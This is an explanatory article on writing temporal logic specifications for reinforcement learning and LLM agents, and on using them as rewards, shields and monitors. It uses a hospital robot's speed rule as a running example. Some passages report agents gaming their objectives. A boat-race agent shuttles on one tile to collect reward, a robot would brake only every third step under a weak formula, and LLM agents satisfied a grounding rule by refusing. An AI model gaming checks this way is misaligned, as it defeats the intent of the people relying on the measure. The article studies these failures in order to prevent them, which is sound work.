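# Temporal logic specifications for reinforcement learning agents, and why they are hard to write

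## What is a temporal logic specification of a reinforcement learning agent?

A temporal logic specification is a formula about the order and timing of events. The formula is either true or false for a step-by-step record of what a system did, so it divides all possible runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Computer scientists first wrote such formulas for programs and circuits. Researchers now also write them for reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions to take. They use the formulas to train the agents, block some of their actions and check their behaviour afterwards. The formulas are short and have exact meanings, but engineers often write one that doesn't match what they meant. This can happen even with a plain rule, such as one for a hospital delivery robot which says that when a person comes near, the robot must be slow within two steps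 and stay slow until the person has gone.

### States, actions and traces

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent does not know T at the outset and has to learn a policy by trial and error, in a simulator or in the world. Researchers usually judge a policy by its expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where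 the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For the hospital robot, the state might contain its position, its wheel speed, and the readings of a laser scanner and two cameras. A speed rule would be awkward to write in terms of camera pixels, so the engineer chooses a few propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single step, and supplies a labelling function L that computes which of them are true from the raw state. This example needs only two propositions, *person* (a person is near) and *slow* (the robot is moving slowly). L might make *person* true when a detector finds a human within two metres, and *slow* true when the wheel speed is below 0.3 metres per second. L turns a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … into a trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, where each L(sᵢ) is the set of propositions that are true at step i. The set {person, slow}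 means that someone is near and the robot is slow, and {} means that neither is true.

Whether a formula is true depends on the world only through the labeling function L. If the detector misses a child, the trace contains no *person* at that step, and the formula can be true even though the robot speeds past the child.

### What a reward on single states leaves out

An ordinary reward function r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must go from s to t and then return to s. The agent passes through the same places on both legs, and the right direction depends on whether it has already been to t. The reward for a given move is the same on both legs, so it cannot favour one direction on the way out and the other on the way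 back.

The lack of memory also creates loopholes. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, describe a boat-race environment in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers wanted the agent to complete laps around the course, but it learned to collect points by moving back and forth on one tile. Each rewarded move would be part of a good lap, but the reward did not require the agent to visit the tiles in order.

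*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of a subtler failure. An agent must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads straight to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever. Since a₁ always breaks the requirement, a₂ is the better choice for any p below 1. Suppose the designer sets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor γ of 0.8. Any penalty above 0.16 then produces the right choice when p is 0.1, but no penalty does when p is 0.3. A stuck agent receives the penalty at every later step, which adds up after discounting to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty is therefore 1.5r for a₂ but only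 r for a₁, so raising r widens the gap.

Littman and colleagues generalize from this by treating a reward function as a kind of program and the MDP as its input. Designers would like the same program to work on every input, but rewards often have to change when the environment does. The specification "reach the goal without touching a bad state" correctly describes the task at any value of p.

The argument applies only to rewards on the raw state, and a designer can add memory to the state. If the state records whether the agent has already touched something bad, the reward function can penalize the agent only once, and the problem in the example disappears. Reward machines, small automata that track an agent's progress and reward it accordingly, work this way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, treats a temporal formula as a declarative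 description of what should happen and a reward machine as a procedure for rewarding the agent. Formulas are also not strictly more expressive than rewards. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. They proved that linear temporal logic, reward machines and three other formalisms can each express a task that the other four cannot.

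### The operators and their exact meaning

Temporal logic was used to specify programs before it was used on learning agents. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to state what it means for an operating system to be correct. For a program that computes an answer and stops, correctness is a relation between input and output. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so it has no final output to check. Pnueli instead used invariance, a property that holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, in which one kind of event always leads sooner or later to another, as a request leads to a response. The paper's general model of a system already covered programs that drive robots. In 1996 Bacchus and colleagues used temporal logic to define rewards that depend on sequences of events, and Littman and colleagues later proposed a probabilistic variant for specifying reinforcement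 learning tasks.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It is called linear because each formula describes a single sequence of steps, without considering what else might have happened. In the table below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and the trace is infinite.

| Formula | Read aloud | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
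| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every step j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step k ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including k |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at every step j ≥ i |

A proposition is true at step i if it belongs to the i-th set of the trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Because the agent and its environment can behave randomly, one policy can produce many traces. The natural score for a policy is then the probability that its trace satisfies the formula.

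Some definitions in the table differ from everyday English. The present counts as part of the future, so F φ is true if φ is true now. φ U ψ requires ψ to happen. If ψ is true at once, φ need never be true, and once ψ has happened, φ can be true or false. Weak until does not require ψ to happen, as long as φ stays true forever. Even specialists sometimes reverse the two sides when they put until into words. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi describe φ₁ U φ₂ in English as though φ₂ had to hold until φ₁ does, although their formal definition has the order right.

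With these operators, familiar reinforcement learning tasks can be written as one-line formulas. Littman and colleagues write F p for driving a car to the top of a hill, G ¬q for never dropping a balanced pole, and F(p ∧ F q) for a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and then deliver them. Swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G p, "eventually always p". The task of the agent with the slippery action is ¬b U g, which means avoiding bad states until it reaches the goal. For the boat race, Alechina and Logan use four clauses of the same pattern, such as G(up → X(¬up U right)). This means that whenever the boat is on the "up" tile, it must stay off that tile from the next step until it reaches the "right" tile, which rules out shuttling back and forth.

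### Runs that end

Training usually proceeds in episodes that end, so many researchers prefer LTLf, the same language interpreted over finite traces. The definitions of F, G and U stay the same, except that the steps j and k must lie before the end of the trace. Weak until means that φ holds until ψ does or until the trace ends.

On finite traces, "next" has two versions because the last step has no successor. The strong next, X φ, is true only if there is a next step and φ is true there. The weak next, N φ, is true if φ is true at the next step or if there is no next step. So at the last step, X φ is false and N φ is true, whatever φ is. On infinite traces, the two are equivalent.

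Authors and tools use different notation for the strong and weak next operators. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses X for the strong next. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) uses X for the weak next and X[!] for the strong next. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) also writes the strong next as X[!]. Copying a formula unchanged from one convention to the other can therefore change its truth value at the last step.

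Nested operators can lose their distinct meanings on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, G F dock means that the robot keeps returning to its charging dock forever, while F G dock means that from some point on it never leaves. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both formulas mean only that the robot is at the dock at the last step. Formulas that connect the operators through an "if" remain useful. For example, G(call → F answer) means that every call gets an answer before the run ends.

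### Thresholds and time windows

In LTL every fact is true or false and time is a count of steps. Engineers who work on circuits or vehicles deal with voltages, distances and seconds. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic for them that is now known as signal temporal logic, STL. Its basic statements can compare a real-valued signal with a constant, as in x < 1, and its temporal operators can carry a time window. A later overview, Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, contains this example:

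G( |x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1) )

The symbol ↑trigger marks when a trigger signal switches on. The signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever the trigger switches on, x must also come between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and then remain there for at least 300. A comparison such as |x| < 1 serves the same purpose as a labelling function, with the advantage that the threshold is visible in the formula.

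STL can also be used to measure by how much a trace satisfies or breaks a formula. The statement x < 1 gets the value 1 − x, which is positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. F takes the largest value in its window and G the smallest. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure as part of a training reward. They also note that a window can set a deadline but no STL formula expresses "as soon as possible", so they had to add that goal to the reward separately. Their traces come in discrete steps, so they read a window [t₁, t₂] as the steps t₁, t₁ + 1, …, t₂. The hospital robot's rule needs a window of this kind.

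### Safety and liveness

Requirements differ in whether they can be seen to fail at a definite moment. "The robot never hits anyone", written G ¬collision, fails at the first collision, and nothing the robot does later can repair that. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel", written F delivered, never visibly fails, because the parcel could still arrive however long it has been missing.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety from liveness by treating a property as a set of infinite traces. A property is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a trace in the set. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls such a beginning a bad prefix. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a trace in the set. A monitor, a program that reads the trace as it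 unfolds, can therefore detect any violation of a safety property after finitely many steps, but it can never establish that a liveness property has been violated.

Many requirements mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their example, "until", the formula φ U ψ combines a safety part, that φ does not stop holding before ψ happens, with a liveness part, that ψ does happen. Weak until keeps only the safety part. These terms fit finite traces less well, as De Giacomo and Vardi remark, because a run that ends without a delivery has violated F delivered.

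### The hospital robot's rule

The intended formula for the robot is

G(person → F[0,2](slow W ¬person))

and an engineer can read it aloud from left to right:

- G( … ): at every step of the run,
- person → … : if a person is near at that step,
- F[0,2]( … ): then at that step, the next one or the one after it, a stretch begins
- slow W ¬person: in which the robot is slow at every step until the person is no longer near, however long that takes.

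The window adds no expressive power to plain LTL, since F[0,2] φ is shorthand for φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ. The choice of W over U matters when a patient sits down beside the robot and never leaves. The robot would then violate slow U ¬person even if it stayed slow the whole time, whereas W requires only that it stay slow for as long as the person is there. Using W also makes the formula a safety property, meaning that any violation can be proved from a finite prefix of the trace.

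The rule does not require the robot to slow down if someone is near for only one or two steps, because the person has gone before the window closes. For longer visits, the robot only needs to make sure it meets the condition at the first step. If it is slow from some step inside that first window until the person leaves, it also meets the condition at every later step of the visit.

Take a trace of four steps, numbered from 0:

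{person}; {person, slow}; {person, slow}; {}

At step 0 a person is near, so a stretch of the required kind must begin at step 0, 1 or 2. It cannot begin at step 0, because the robot is not slow then and the person has not gone. It can begin at step 1, because the robot is slow at steps 1 and 2 and the person has gone at step 3. The same stretch meets the requirement at step 1, and the part of it from step 2 onward meets the requirement at step 2. At step 3 nobody is near, so the "if" part is false and the implication is true. The implication therefore holds at every step, so the trace satisfies the formula.

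The next trace has five steps:

{}; {person}; {person}; {person}; {person}

The implication holds at step 0 because nobody is near. At step 1 a person appears, so a slow stretch must begin at step 1, 2 or 3. At each of these steps the person is still near and the robot is not slow, so no slow stretch can begin. The implication is therefore false at step 1, and one false step makes G false for the whole trace. Steps 0 to 3 form a bad prefix because nothing at step 4 or later could undo the breach.

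A run that stops too early is harder to judge. Suppose the episode ends just as someone walks up, so the trace is only {}; {person}. With the strong next inside the window, the formula is false, because no slow stretch began. With the weak next, φ ∨ N(φ ∨ N φ), it is true, because the robot still had two steps left to begin one when the recording stopped. Either reading is defensible, and the engineer has to pick one. For the two longer traces, both readings give the same result.

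A formula is one of three forms a specification can take. An engineer can instead label single states or steps, for instance by marking a step unacceptable whenever the robot is fast and a person is near. Or the engineer can collect whole traces like the ones above, label each acceptable or unacceptable, and have a learning program find a rule that separates them.

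## How does a formula train, restrict or judge an agent?

A formula only sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. To affect an agent, an engineer must connect the formula to the reward during training, to the list of actions the agent may take, or to a program that reads the trace and reports on it. Most of these methods first convert the formula into a small state machine that reads the trace one step at a time.

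### From formula to automaton to reward

Take an agent that crosses a frozen lake, laid out as a grid, and must reach a goal without ever stepping into a hole: F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Judging a run does not require its whole history. It is enough to know whether the agent has touched a hole and whether it has reached the goal. A finite automaton with three states can store this. It starts in q₀ and changes state according to the propositions that are true at each step:

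| Current state | Meaning | Next state if neither is true | Next state if only *goal* is true | Next state if *hole* is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no goal and no hole so far | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₁ (accepting) | goal reached, no hole so far | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₂ | hole touched | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

A finite trace satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in q₁. An infinite trace satisfies it if the automaton reaches q₁ and never leaves. Formulas that require something to keep happening, such as G F dock, need a Büchi automaton. This kind of automaton accepts a trace if the trace takes it through an accepting state infinitely often.

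During training the automaton runs alongside the environment. When the agent enters a new environment state, the labelling function computes which propositions are true, and the automaton uses them to update its own state. The policy chooses an action for each pair (s, q) of environment state and automaton state. These pairs and the transitions between them form the product, which has at most 16 × 3 = 48 states for a lake of 16 cells and an automaton with three states. A reward on the product can depend on the current state alone, because q records the part of the history that is relevant to the formula. The agent that had to go from s to t and back can therefore tell the two legs apart.

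The simplest reward is 1 when the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses this reward as its baseline. With it, the designer in Littman and colleagues' example has no penalty to tune, because the action that always passes through a bad state leads to q₂ and earns no reward.

This reward still doesn't match the formula exactly. An agent that reaches the goal, collects ten points and then falls into a hole keeps the ten points even though the run violates the formula. Adalat and Belardinelli reduce this mismatch by replacing every reward after a safety violation with a fixed number that is zero or negative. A car that has run a red light, for instance, can't get any more positive reward by achieving its other goals. A designer could instead give a single reward of 1 at the end of each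 episode that satisfies the formula. Without discounting, the expected reward would then equal the probability of satisfying the formula, but the agent would get no signal until an episode succeeded.

The common format for such devices is the reward machine, an automaton with a reward on each transition, which Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine for the lake could give a reward of 1 for the move from q₀ to q₁ and 0 for every other move. An engineer can draw one by hand or compile it from a formula, and the learning algorithm works the same way in either case. The explicit states also help when rewards are rare. A program can count how many transitions separate each state from acceptance and give a small bonus for progress, using a scheme that Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonus helps with a task made of ten errands in order,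 but not with the lake, where a single transition separates the start from acceptance however far away the goal is.

### Learning without building the automaton

In the worst case, the kind of Büchi automaton that reinforcement learning methods use grows double-exponentially with the length of its formula. Some tasks have no finite automaton. An example is "do errand a any number of times, then errand b the same number of times", which requires counting without an upper limit, and a finite set of states cannot do that.

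*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton state q in the policy's input with the internal features of a neural network called the predictor. The predictor estimates, from the run so far, the probability that the run will satisfy the specification. To train it, the designer only needs a way to check whether finished runs satisfied the specification.

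The method relies on the chance of success differing between automaton states. Brozovich and colleagues proved that the states can then be told apart by the predictor's estimates, as long as the predictor's error is less than a quarter of the smallest gap between those chances. This condition is hard to meet early in training, when nearly every run fails and all the chances are close to zero.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, visit a third whenever it had been to a fourth, and avoid a forbidden area and a second robot. The actor-predictor earned an average reward of 0.0905 over five training runs. Two methods with access to the automaton earned 0.0724 (CyclER) and 0.0566. The actor-predictor's lead over CyclER is smaller than the variation among CyclER's runs (± 0.0216), and the actor-predictor was the slowest to learn. The result was clearer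 on the counting task, where four of five runs learned to do nine of each errand and the fifth got stuck at one. CyclER reached two, using an automaton that had 137 states even though it was cut off at a count of 15.

### Robustness as a reward

The lake automaton gives no reward to an agent that stops one cell short of the goal or to one that never moves. The robustness value of signal temporal logic can distinguish near misses from complete failures. A simplified version of the hospital robot's rule requires the speed to be below 0.3 metres per second whenever a person is closer than 2 metres at that same step. With d for distance and v for speed, this is G(d < 2 → v < 0.3). "If A then B" means "not A, or B", and "or" takes the larger of two values, so the value at each step is the larger of d − 2 and 0.3 − v.

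| Step | d | v | d − 2 | 0.3 − v | Value at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

G takes the smallest value, so the robustness of the trace is −0.2. This means the robot broke the rule and was 0.2 metres per second too fast at its worst moment. If it repeats the run at 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.5 at step 1, the robustness rises to −0.1. A true-or-false reward would be the same for both runs.

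The robustness value depends on the units, however. With speed in centimetres per second, 0.3 − v at step 1 becomes 30 − 50 = −20, so the larger value, and therefore the robustness of the trace, is now −0.5. The trace still violates the formula, but the agent now improves its score by keeping more distance instead of by slowing down. The value also reflects only the worst step, and some methods compute it only after the run ends.

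Adalat and Belardinelli address these problems with quantitative reward monitors. Every proposition gets a value between 0 and 1. For a cart that balances a pole, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright, 0 when it leans by 0.209 radians or more, and about 0.76 at 0.05 radians. The monitor keeps running values in registers, such as the smallest so far for G and the largest so far for F, and pays a reward from them at every step. Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with true-or-false monitors and with each environment's original hand-written reward in 12 standard environments. They measured task completion with a score hidden from the agent and averaged it over training. Five of the results, in per cent, were:

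| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one in all of the 12 environments except Frozen Lake, though sometimes by very little. Distance to the goal is misleading in grid worlds like Frozen Lake because it ignores obstacles and draws the agent into dead ends. The hand-written reward was the best of the three in nine environments. So graded formulas avoid much of the harm that true-or-false rewards do to learning, but on these tasks they seldom train an agent better than a reward someone has already tuned.

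### A limit on what training can guarantee

Even with a correct formula and a good reward, there is a limit to what any learning algorithm can guarantee. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies the standard "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The paper proves that an algorithm can provide this guarantee in every environment if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "The light is on for the first two steps" meets this condition, but F goal and G ¬hole do not, because the agent could still reach a goal or a hole after any fixed number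 of steps.

Their explanation uses two environments that look almost identical. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, either of which usually leaves it in g. In the first environment, action a₁ leads to the goal h with a small probability p, and a₂ leads to a trap q with the same probability. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that always picks the action that can lead to h will eventually reach it, so it satisfies F h with probability 1, while an agent that always picks the other action satisfies F h with probability 0.

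Until the agent has seen itself leave g, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of seeing this in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 1% for 10,000 tries when p is one in a million. For a failure rate δ of 0.1, Yang and colleagues' bound requires at least 1,600 samples when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every case. The same pair of environments causes the same problem for G ¬q, so safety formulas, including the hospital robot's rule, are affected too.

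Formulas with a fixed horizon avoid the problem because rare events matter less over a limited number of steps. If only the first 100 steps count, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step affects at most one run in 10,000, so an agent that has never seen it loses almost nothing by ignoring it. The same event is almost certain to happen in an infinite run.

The theorem concerns guarantees across all environments, so it does not predict failure in any particular one. Researchers have several ways around it, each at a price:

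- They can make runs end. If every episode stops after at most H steps, then H steps settle every formula. The specification then leaves open what the agent does after step H.
- They can discount the future, so that distant events count for less. The agent then optimizes something other than the formula itself. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such relaxed objectives are learnable with a guarantee, but they did not prove it.
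- They can restrict themselves to formulas with explicit time limits, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps".
- They can assume something about the environment, such as a smallest possible value for any transition probability, which rules out the hardest cases.

Most practical work already uses episodes of limited length. A trained policy can still often fail to satisfy a correct formula, which is one reason to also restrict the agent's actions directly.

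### Shields

A shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety property. To build one, an engineer needs both the formula and a model of how the environment responds to actions, because an action can make a later violation unavoidable. If the hospital robot needs two steps to brake from full speed, the shield has to start braking as soon as a person appears, because it would be too late by the time the window was about to close.

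*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python tool that computes shields and connects them to standard training software. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a risk threshold. For each state and action, the tool computes the probability that the agent will break the property if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Suppose a step east has a 10% chance of ending in a hole and otherwise leads to a cell where the lowest achievable risk is 2%. The step's risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks it. If every available action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

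The tool can apply the shield before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the list, so the learning algorithm must handle a changing list. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice, for example with braking. This works with any algorithm, but it can distort learning because the executed action may differ from the agent's choice. Other researchers use the same two terms for shielding during training and after it.

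In one test, agents had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Those with shields earned a high reward early and had few accidents. The agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another test, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling opponent. It learned to do both with a shield threshold of zero, but without a shield it never learned to avoid being caught.

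These guarantees apply to the model, which someone has to write. Pranger and Könighofer automate the writing for their own grid worlds, but the tool still works only for small state spaces. The threshold also applies to one action at a time and assumes safe behaviour afterwards, so an agent that repeatedly takes actions with risk just below it can build up a much larger total risk.

Shields mostly enforce safety properties, because with a liveness property such as F delivered there is no definite moment when a shield must step in. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) handle liveness by shifting the agent's action probabilities towards actions that make progress. An operator can change the strength of the shift while the system runs, for instance to send a robot to its charger more urgently when its battery is low.

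### Monitors

A monitor only reads the trace and does not change the agent's actions. The lake automaton becomes a monitor if it reports its state instead of giving a reward. In q₂ it reports a permanent violation. In q₀ and q₁ it reports that the outcome is undecided, because the agent could still reach the goal or fall into a hole. When a run is finished, the automaton's last state determines the verdict.

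Running a monitor takes little time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that many checks took about 1.4 microseconds each. The researchers also ran the same four rules through an independent monitoring program, which reported violations at the same six points in 18 traces. Such agreement is good evidence that a monitor implements its formula correctly, but not that the formula expresses what its author meant.

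### Rules for language-model agents

Since 2025 many researchers have applied temporal rules to agents built on large language models. These agents act by calling tools, for example to search a database or issue a refund, and each call is a step in a trace. Many of the rules concern order, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, 2026) reports experiments in which language models that judged whole runs became much less accurate as the distance between relevant events and the number of rules increased. A small model that only labelled individual steps, combined with a formula that checked the temporal rules against those labels, matched or beat the strongest models acting as judges.

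Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a shield for agents that follow written company procedures. Their running example is a travel manual. It requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat left. Language models translate the manual into formulas once, in advance. The first rule becomes

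¬(booked_train ∨ booked_flight) W checked_distance

for each pair of cities, and the task itself becomes F(booked_train_ok ∨ booked_flight_ok). The system turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. From the game it computes which calls are unsafe in each situation and which bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks details such as the ticket class. A language model serves as the labelling function and turns free text, such as a distance report, into propositions.

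Suppose an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The agent tries to book a flight without checking the distance, so the shield blocks the call, shows the agent the rule and suggests the check. The distance is 700 kilometres, so flying is allowed. The agent then tries to book business class, which the shield blocks because the request gave no urgent reason, and finally books economy. If the agent had tried to stop before booking anything, the shield would have blocked that too.

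Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the shield raised this rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On banking tasks, it raised the rate for the much weaker Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76%. But on retail tasks, it raised Haiku 4.5's rate only from 23% to 26%.

Other systems use the same idea. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call as the model writes it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models also completed slightly more tasks. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each call against the history before it. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of violations,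 and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used a single set of rules to score finished runs, block calls and train a model. The score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. Blocking ignores rules that require something to happen eventually, because a run can't be known to have failed them until it ends. Blocking a call with a warning, but letting it through if the agent repeated it, improved the scores of five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst of the three settings for four of the seven, because the models lost the chance to recover. Training a small model with the score as half of its reward raised its accuracy on the full test set from 13.4% to 57.2%. The other half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution, so the rules may not explain the whole gain.

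### What a wrong formula does

All of these methods take the formula as given. Suppose the hospital robot's engineer leaves out the part about staying slow and writes G(person → F[0,2] slow). This only requires the robot to be slow at one step in every three while someone is near. If the robot also earns a reward for quick deliveries, it will learn to brake at every third step and speed up in between. Its measured success rate could still reach 100%, because success is measured with the same faulty formula.

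Elkoussy and Perez had a similar problem with a rule that every name in an agent's answer must appear in the output of some tool. A refusal contains no names, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. When they told the larger models to answer only from evidence, most of the improvement on this rule came from refusals.

A shield lets harmful actions through if its formula is too weak and blocks harmless ones if it is too strict. Anand and colleagues point out that if their no-flight rule did not track the route, one short trip would ban flights between all cities. An agent could then never complete a legitimate long-distance booking. Their translation process tests the formulas on example runs, but they note that passing these tests does not prove the formulas capture every requirement.

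A faulty monitor misleads the people who rely on its reports but leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from security benchmarks through temporal monitors. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which cites the study, general-purpose rules raised alarms on 29.3% of the harmless runs. The hospital engineer's mistake would have the opposite effect, with the monitor reporting no violation while the robot sped past a patient at two of every three steps.

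## What must an engineer settle before unwanted behaviour becomes a formula?

A hospital would ask an engineer for a robot that does not endanger people. To turn that request into a formula such as G(person → F[0,2](slow W ¬person)), the engineer would have to choose propositions, thresholds and time windows. Any of these choices can be wrong even if every operator in the formula is right.

### From a sentence to a formula

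A robot cannot tell from a single step whether it is endangering someone, so the engineer has to pick facts that stand in for "endanger". The running example uses *person* and *slow*, on the assumption that a robot hurts people mainly by hitting them at speed. The formula would still be true if the robot blocked a fire exit, dragged a drip line behind it or pinned someone against a wall at 0.2 metres per second. To cover any of these, the engineer needs another proposition and usually another formula.

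The numbers depend on each other. Suppose a step lasts half a second, the robot drives at 0.8 metres per second, and someone walks towards it at 1.2. The gap closes at 2 metres per second, so a robot that notices the person at 2 metres reaches them one second later, just as the two-step window ends. It could stay at full speed until a moment before the collision without breaking the rule. A larger radius or a shorter window would fix this, but in a busy corridor the robot might then rarely be allowed to drive at normal speed.

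Exceptions are awkward too. A nurse behind a glass partition may be within two metres, but the robot can't hit them. The engineer could add a proposition *glass* and change the condition to person ∧ ¬glass. But if the nurse walks from the corridor to the far side of the glass, the robot has already begun a slow stretch, and the formula requires it to continue until nobody is near. The exception therefore has to appear twice:

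G((person ∧ ¬glass) → F[0,2](slow W (¬person ∨ glass)))

Finally, the engineer has to make assumptions about the environment. A monitor can check the rule anywhere, but a shield can enforce it only if the robot can brake within two steps. The robot may be able to do that on a dry floor with a light load but not on a wet floor with a heavy one.

### Why a prohibition is harder to write than a task

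Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, give a standard example, a robot that must reach a goal within H steps and avoid c obstacles:

F[0,H] goal ∧ G[0,H](¬o₁ ∧ ¬o₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬o_c)

The task needs one proposition, while the prohibition needs one for every obstacle. Overlooking a way to reach the goal does little harm, because the agent can find it during training. But if the designer overlooks an obstacle, the formula accepts runs that drive into it. If the shortest path leads through that obstacle, an agent rewarded for speed will learn to take that path.

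A prohibition can also name the bad outcome without listing the routes to it. G ¬collision covers every way of colliding, including ways nobody has thought of, but it covers no other kind of danger. Where a sensor can detect the outcome, this is the better way to write the rule. However, a bumper switch detects a collision only after it has happened. A shield has to predict collisions to prevent them, so the environment model must include the routes that the formula leaves out.

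A few hard safety rules are enough for some systems. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, and one obvious safety rule is that the oxygen must never run out. The game tracks the oxygen level, so the proposition is easy to compute. It is less clear that a few rules are enough for machines that move among people. Traffic law is a good test, because lawmakers and courts have spent decades listing what drivers must not do.

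### Traffic law as a test

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated part of the German road traffic regulations into LTL. They wrote each rule as G(premise → conclusion), with the negation of every exception added to the premise. They then broke both sides down into propositions that a program can compute from a map and the positions and speeds of vehicles.

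They considered only passenger cars on dual carriageways, with no pedestrians, cyclists, breakdowns, indicator signals, road signs or poor visibility. They analysed about a dozen rules and published formulas for six. These cover passing on the right, the gap to the car behind when changing lanes, the speed advantage needed for overtaking, the distance to the car ahead, accelerating while being overtaken, and the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends. They left lane selection and right of way to future work.

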